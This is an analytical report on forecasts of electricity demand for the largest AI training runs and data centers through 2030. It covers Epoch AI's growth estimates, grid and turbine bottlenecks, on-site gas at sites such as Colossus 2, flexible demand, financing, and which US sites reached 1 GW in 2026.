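The forecast starts from a power demand of about 80 MW for the largest training runs at the beginning of 2025. To get this figure, Epoch AI fitted a line to models that ranked in the top five by compute, then raised it to about the 80th percentile of the scatter so that it would follow the largest runs instead of the average. Growth of 2.2x to 2.9x a year gives 0.9 to 2.0 GW in 2028 and 4.1 to 16.4 GW in 2030, which Epoch AI rounds to 1–2 GW and 4–16 GW.

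The white paper also describes the starting point as "around 100 MW", which would give a range of 5 to 20 GW for 2030. Starting from EPRI's figure for Grok 3, 150 MW, would nearly double the published range:

| Growth a year | From 80 MW | From 100 MW | From 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2x | 4.1 GW | 5.2 GW | 7.7 GW |
| 2.6x | 9.5 GW | 11.9 GW | 17.8 GW |
| 2.9x | 16.4 GW | 20.5 GW | 30.8 GW |

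Starting from Grok 3 would carry its lead over the trend forward to 2030, the same risk as starting from Colossus in the supercomputer forecast. But the range of 4 to 16 GW accounts for uncertainty about growth but not about whether to start from 80 or 150 MW. The figures are for the beginning of 2030 and would more than double by the end of that year at the same growth rates.

Others have adopted the forecast. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 4–16 GW as the result of current growth rates in training power, but only the low end follows from the growth rate since 2018. Reaching 16 GW would require considerably faster growth. Ostrovsky gives 10 GW by the end of the decade, close to the forecast's median.

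### Larger clusters or slower compute growth

The forecast is higher than the historical trend mainly because Epoch AI expects run lengths to grow more slowly while compute keeps growing at the same rate, so developers would have to expand their clusters faster. If they instead accepted a fairly small slowdown in compute growth, power would not need to grow faster than before. With power still growing 2.2x a year, efficiency 1.42x and duration 1.15x, training compute would grow 3.6x a year, which is at the bottom of the forecast's interval.

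Efficiency raises a similar problem. In the formula, more efficient chips reduce power, and switching to 8-bit training alone halves the power needed in 2030. With a starting power of 80 MW and middle values for the other inputs, the forecast is about 12.5 GW without the switch and 6.4 GW with it. But 8-bit arithmetic also makes each chip faster, so developers may train larger models on the same hardware. The past decade partly supports this, since power roughly doubled every year despite large improvements in chips and number formats.

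You and Owen acknowledge both problems. They defend their method by pointing out that compute growth has been stable at around 4x a year since 2018 despite many changes in the industry. They also argue that technical factors may hold it near that rate. Even if a much better chip appeared, developers would need time to prepare more data and run experiments before they could use it to train a much larger model.

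Epoch AI's second forecast, the "historic baseline", does not depend on the three factors. It extends the past growth in training power, 2.2x a year, and reaches about 4 GW in 2030. Epoch AI presents it as an alternative because limits on training duration might slow the growth of compute instead of speeding up the growth of clusters. The baseline is the better central estimate if developers choose how fast to expand their clusters and accept whatever compute results, while the higher forecast is better if they aim for a particular amount of compute.

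Power demand in 2030 could fall below even the baseline forecast. If a training run's power demand grew from 80 MW at 1.9x a year, the rate for leading AI supercomputers, it would reach only 2.0 GW in 2030. The power demand of training runs can grow faster than that of the largest supercomputers for a while, because runs have often left much of the available capacity unused. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required.

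Both forecasts could fail if compute growth slows sharply for other reasons. According to EPRI, 4x growth will almost certainly end by the 2030s, because clusters would otherwise cost hundreds of billions of dollars. More efficient training methods could also slow growth. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute, and its training needed around 3 MW, compared with 22 MW for Llama. Yet such gains have not slowed spending. Algorithms for language models have improved about 3x a year over the past decade, and developers have used the savings to build better models.

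Data from 2026 suggest that the supply of compute is still growing, but perhaps more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, while compute spending has grown 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. In the forecast, the computing performance used for the largest training run grows about 3.7x a year (4.2 / 1.15). If the world's stock of chips grew 2.5x a year, the largest run's share of it would have to rise nearly sevenfold in five years to match the forecast.

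The largest training runs can grow faster than the total supply of AI chips because they use a small fraction of it, but they cannot do so indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build new capacity. These delays would first slow the growth of a company's total compute, and the company could still enlarge its biggest run by giving it a larger share of that compute.

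The forecast implies that the largest training run will draw about 370 to 620 MW by December 2026. Any of the three largest sites could power such a run on its own, but companies also need their chips for other work. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs used less than a quarter of research and development compute at each of three developers, including OpenAI, and that the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

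## Whether electricity supply will limit the growth

The forecasts of 9 GW for the largest AI supercomputer and 4 to 16 GW for the largest training run extrapolate from past growth in demand. They do not model how quickly utilities can connect new sites or how many turbines manufacturers can build. Epoch AI examined power bottlenecks separately in its 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* and concluded that training compute could keep growing 4x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. The industry's total demand matters as well as the largest run's, because every site competes for the same turbines, transformers and grid connections.

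### Total AI power capacity

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW. That is close to the peak demand of New York State (31 GW) and well above that of the Netherlands (19 GW). Epoch AI added up the thermal design power of the chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to account for overhead. Because the estimate is based on sales, it includes chips that buyers had not yet installed.

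The white paper by EPRI and Epoch AI, published in August 2025, started from a much lower figure of 5 GW in the United States, or 10 GW worldwide if the US has half of the total. It projected about 100 GW worldwide in 2030. Part of the gap between 10 and 30 GW comes from the multiplier, since the 30 GW estimate would be 24 GW with Epoch AI's older factor of 2.0. The rest probably comes from chips sold during 2025 and the roughness of the earlier baseline.

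To reach the projected 100 GW, the industry would need to grow tenfold from a baseline of 10 GW, but only 3.3-fold from a baseline of 30 GW. If it doubled every year from 30 GW, it would pass 100 GW in autumn 2027.

Data on individual sites give a rough check. The 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracked in late November 2026 had a combined facility power of 20.4 GW. If they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity and are about as efficient as the rest, the world total is around 44 GW, but it could be anywhere from 26 to 68 GW because their share is uncertain. On average, data centers typically use 60 to 80% of their power capacity.

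Most of the argument about supply concerns the United States. Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* put the sector's demand at 30 to 80 GW by 2030, and used 100 GW to test whether supply could cope with aggressive growth.

### Why supply might hold growth back

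The main constraint is getting connected to the grid, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. Before a power plant or data center can connect, the grid operator has to study how the connection will change power flows and whether the network needs upgrades. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and now waits 55 months. A large data center takes about half that time to build. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to 1 GW.

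Equipment is also scarce. Lead times for transformers have grown from 24–30 months to four or five years, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, and the utility AEP Ohio has paused all new data-center connections. Nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-center capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellations. That figure covers all data centers, though, and companies can cancel projects for reasons other than power.

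The wait for gas turbines affects the choice of power plant. Epoch AI says a large combined-cycle plant, which uses its waste heat to generate more electricity, takes 36 to 48 months from order to operation. Smaller simple-cycle turbines take 18 to 24 months, which is within the time needed to build a data center. In a handful of cases, simple-cycle turbines based on jet engines cost over 50% more than combined-cycle ones.

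Many residents also object to the sites. In a March 2026 Gallup poll cited by AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centers in their local area. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a Stargate site, has banned future data centers.

### Colossus and the move to on-site gas

xAI's Colossus sites show both how a company can get around the grid and what problems this causes. To power Colossus 2 quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The first group of chips came online in October 2025, less than eight months after land clearing began.

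In April 2026 the civil-rights organization NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that xAI was running turbines without permits. They believed the site had 33. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks data-center projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP sought an emergency order to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

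On November 29, Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was being connected to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, for almost 1 GW more power. The TVA has not confirmed an amount or a date, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

Developers of OpenAI's Stargate sites are building 6.8 GW of their own generating capacity, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect on-site power to supply more than half of new US data-center capacity each year by 2028, because the grid cannot expand fast enough.

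Planned on-site gas capacity for data centers has reached 177 GW, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). Developers will probably build much less. For comparison, the turbine makers GE Vernova and Siemens together expect to be able to produce about 54 GW of turbines a year by 2028, for customers worldwide.

On-site gas power helps developers build data centers faster, but it exposes neighbors to air pollution and noise and adds to carbon emissions. Better Data Center Project estimates that Anthropic's total power use, both on-site and from the grid, could emit 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028.

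### Epoch AI's case that power is a weaker limit

In a December 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain respond to the common argument that China will win the AI race because it can build power plants and the US cannot. They agree that US electricity supply stayed nearly flat for decades. But inflation-adjusted electricity prices also barely changed over the past 20 years, which they take as a sign that Americans had not needed much more power. On this view, the country's poor record of building is weak evidence of how much it could build once demand rises.

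They then look at how the US might supply 100 GW by 2030:

- **Gas:** GE Vernova and Siemens alone plan to produce over 200 GW of turbines by 2030. Grid planners count on about 80% of gas capacity at peak demand.
- **Solar:** Installing 40 GW a year would add 200 GW in five years, worth about 40 GW to data centers that run day and night.
- **Flexible demand:** Data centers that cut their use at peak hours could draw on tens of gigawatts of spare grid capacity, and perhaps over 100 GW.

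Much of the 200 GW of gas capacity would probably go to buyers outside the US. US customers accounted for about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens'. If they received a similar share of the 200 GW, they would get 40 to 80 GW, of which 32 to 64 GW would count at peak, and AI companies would have to share it with other US customers. Other manufacturers would add to this, and AI companies could outbid other buyers, according to the essay. Gas could therefore meet much of the demand, but probably not all of it.

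Epoch AI expects power problems to add months to construction, but not years. This is largely because AI chips cost about ten times as much as power in current frontier data centers, so companies that can afford the chips can also afford expensive electricity.

### Comparing the cost of electricity with the cost of delay

Simple assumptions support the tenfold ratio. A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which costs about $0.5 billion at an illustrative $60 per megawatt-hour. Building such a site costs far more. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the cost of the New Carlisle site at $39.3 billion for 1,037 MW of IT power, or about $32 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

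IT hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost in Epoch AI's breakdown, or about $22 billion per gigawatt. Spread over four years, that is $5.4 billion a year, ten times the annual electricity bill. If the price of electricity tripled, the four-year cost of building and powering the site would rise from about $34 billion to $38 billion, an increase of 12%.

On the same assumptions, a one-month delay that leaves hardware idle wastes about $0.45 billion, nearly as much as a year's electricity costs. This is why companies choose turbines that a utility would consider too expensive.

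But a willingness to pay does not get transformers built sooner if the factories are full. In November 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) described a deal in which Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 GW of generators from the San Antonio firm OnePWR. The price was $2 billion per gigawatt, about 6% of the cost of a site. Anthropic got its generators sooner, but the deal did not increase the number available.

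High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but expansion takes time. *Out of Thin Air*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, argues that shortages of transmission lines, transformers and gas turbines are unlikely to end fully within the next few years. The cost argument is therefore stronger for a single rich company than for the whole industry, and stronger for 2030 than for 2027.

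Companies may also be unable to overcome local opposition with money. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has proposed a 6 GW campus in Cochise County, Arizona, and cites $3.6 billion of grid upgrades, about 2% of the cost of building 6 GW. Arizona's attorney general has nevertheless asked the county to delay its vote, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026).

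### Spreading a training run over several sites

A developer that cannot get enough power in one place can divide a training run among several sites. In the simplest version, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly exchange and combine their updates. The connection between them has to be fast enough that the chips are not idle for long.

In October 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI published a design for a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. The run would be near the middle of the 4–16 GW forecast, but each site would need about 830 MW on average, less than the largest sites already have.

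Microsoft has started to build something similar. It has connected its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network to let them train models together, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The two are about 700 miles apart. The company told SiliconANGLE (2025) that it had spread Fairwater over several regions to get enough power.

Sevilla and Troynikov expect developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers before they turn to decentralized training. Splitting a run across sites leaves its total power demand about the same, so it helps if the local grid is the limit, but not if the whole country is short of turbines or transformers.

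### Data centers that cut their use at peak hours

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, such as hot afternoons when many people run air conditioning, so most of the time there is spare capacity. A data center that agreed to use less power during those hours could connect without the utility having to build as much new capacity.

Epoch AI cites a Duke University study, which estimated that the US grid could supply about 76 GW of new demand if data centers cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, and 126 GW if they cut it by 1%. The 0.25% cut is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, but the study spreads it over about 85 hours, during which data centers would use about a quarter less electricity.

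For a 1 GW site, losing 0.25% of the year's computing would waste about $14 million worth of hardware, on the cost assumptions above. If flexibility gets the site connected even a month earlier, the gain is many times larger than that loss. Training software can already handle interruptions, since chips often fail during large runs.

Grid operators may not be able to rely on flexible demand. Epoch AI warns that nobody has tried it at close to 100 GW and that the study may be too optimistic. The 76 GW is also a national total, and the spare power may not be near the sites that need it.

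Google has agreed to reduce demand at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee. EPRI is running a project to demonstrate this kind of flexibility, and the startup Emerald AI is working on it with Oracle and Nvidia. PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed letting data centers avoid certain charges if they agreed to be cut off first in emergencies, and making this compulsory if too few volunteered. Data centers objected that existing customers would face no such obligation.

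CSIS's *Power Access for AI* notes that electricity markets can pay power producers to reduce output when there is too much supply, but that no framework encourages large consumers to reduce demand when power is scarce. Planners instead assume that every site will draw its full power at once, which raises connection costs.

### Weaker demand and financing

Some researchers think that forecasts of electricity demand are too high. *Load Growth Irrational Exuberance Crashes into DeepSeek*, published in early 2025 by the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, treated DeepSeek's cheap and capable model as evidence against the assumption that AI progress required exponentially more energy. So far, the largest sites do not support this view. Between February 2025 and late November 2026, the record for IT power at one site rose from 278 MW to 1,246 MW, Epoch AI's latest figure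 for Colossus 2, which has overtaken New Carlisle.

The criticism may still apply to utilities' forecasts, which can be too high if they count proposals that nobody will build. It would also become more relevant if AI companies earned less revenue than expected and stopped expanding.

Financing is another possible main limit, and a more immediate one. At $32 billion per gigawatt, growing from 30 to 100 GW would cost about $2.2 trillion. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, the companies would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their reserves to cover the difference.

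AI developers can also shift the financing to others. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Data center owners can borrow against those leases. In a separate analysis of Anthropic in August, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. However, the leases make the construction boom depend on whether a few AI companies can pay.

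### Which sites reached 1 GW in 2026

In November 2025, Epoch AI named five US sites that it expected to reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. Its newer site pages give IT power, so the table converts those figures to facility power using Epoch AI's default peak PUEs. By this measure, three of the five sites had reached 1 GW by the end of November 2026, all later than Epoch AI had expected.

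| Site | Expected to reach 1 GW | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) | Reached 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 on March 23 | 1,090 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 on June 15 | 1,320 | April–June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 636 since June 14 | 760 | No |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 on November 30 | 810 | No |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 824 on November 1 | 1,150 | November 2026 |

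The result does not depend much on the PUE. At 1.4 instead of 1.2, Fairwater Atlanta would have 890 MW and Prometheus 950 MW, and both would still fall short. The dates are less certain, because Epoch AI often infers them from construction progress, assuming by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. These inferences can be wrong. In April 2026, for example, Oracle implied in a post that only 200 MW was running at Abilene, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that analysts then moved the dates for the last two buildings from July to November.

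Some forecasts were wrong for reasons other than delays. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* projects no growth beyond 636 MW, so the original forecast for the site, which Epoch AI had called borderline, was too high. At Prometheus, analysts had assumed that Meta used several buildings for AI, and removed them in April after learning that it did not.

A shortage of power is also easiest to see at Prometheus. Meta put many of its chips there in large weatherproof tents powered by on-site gas plants. Five of the northern tents had roofs by January 2026, but in *Meta Prometheus*, Epoch AI did not expect them to operate until the end of November, when their gas plant would be ready. That gap of about ten months is twice the default. Six more tents looked finished in August 2026 but may have to wait until July 2028 for another plant.

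Waiting for power delayed most of the site by months, as Epoch AI predicted in its essay, but the delay could be almost two years for the last six tents, which account for about 150 MW of IT power. Epoch AI calls the 2028 date behind that estimate conservative.

Colossus 2 reached 1 GW of facility power 13 to 16 months after land clearing began, somewhat slower than the 12 months xAI had projected but much faster than the median site. SpaceX now plans to add about 13 GW in 2027. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) consider this possible in *Elon Is Doing It Again* and have identified more than 9 GW of capacity, of which 3.6 GW was under construction in early November. Even at the pace of Colossus 2, a site where land clearing began that month would not reach 1 GW until December 2027 at the earliest.
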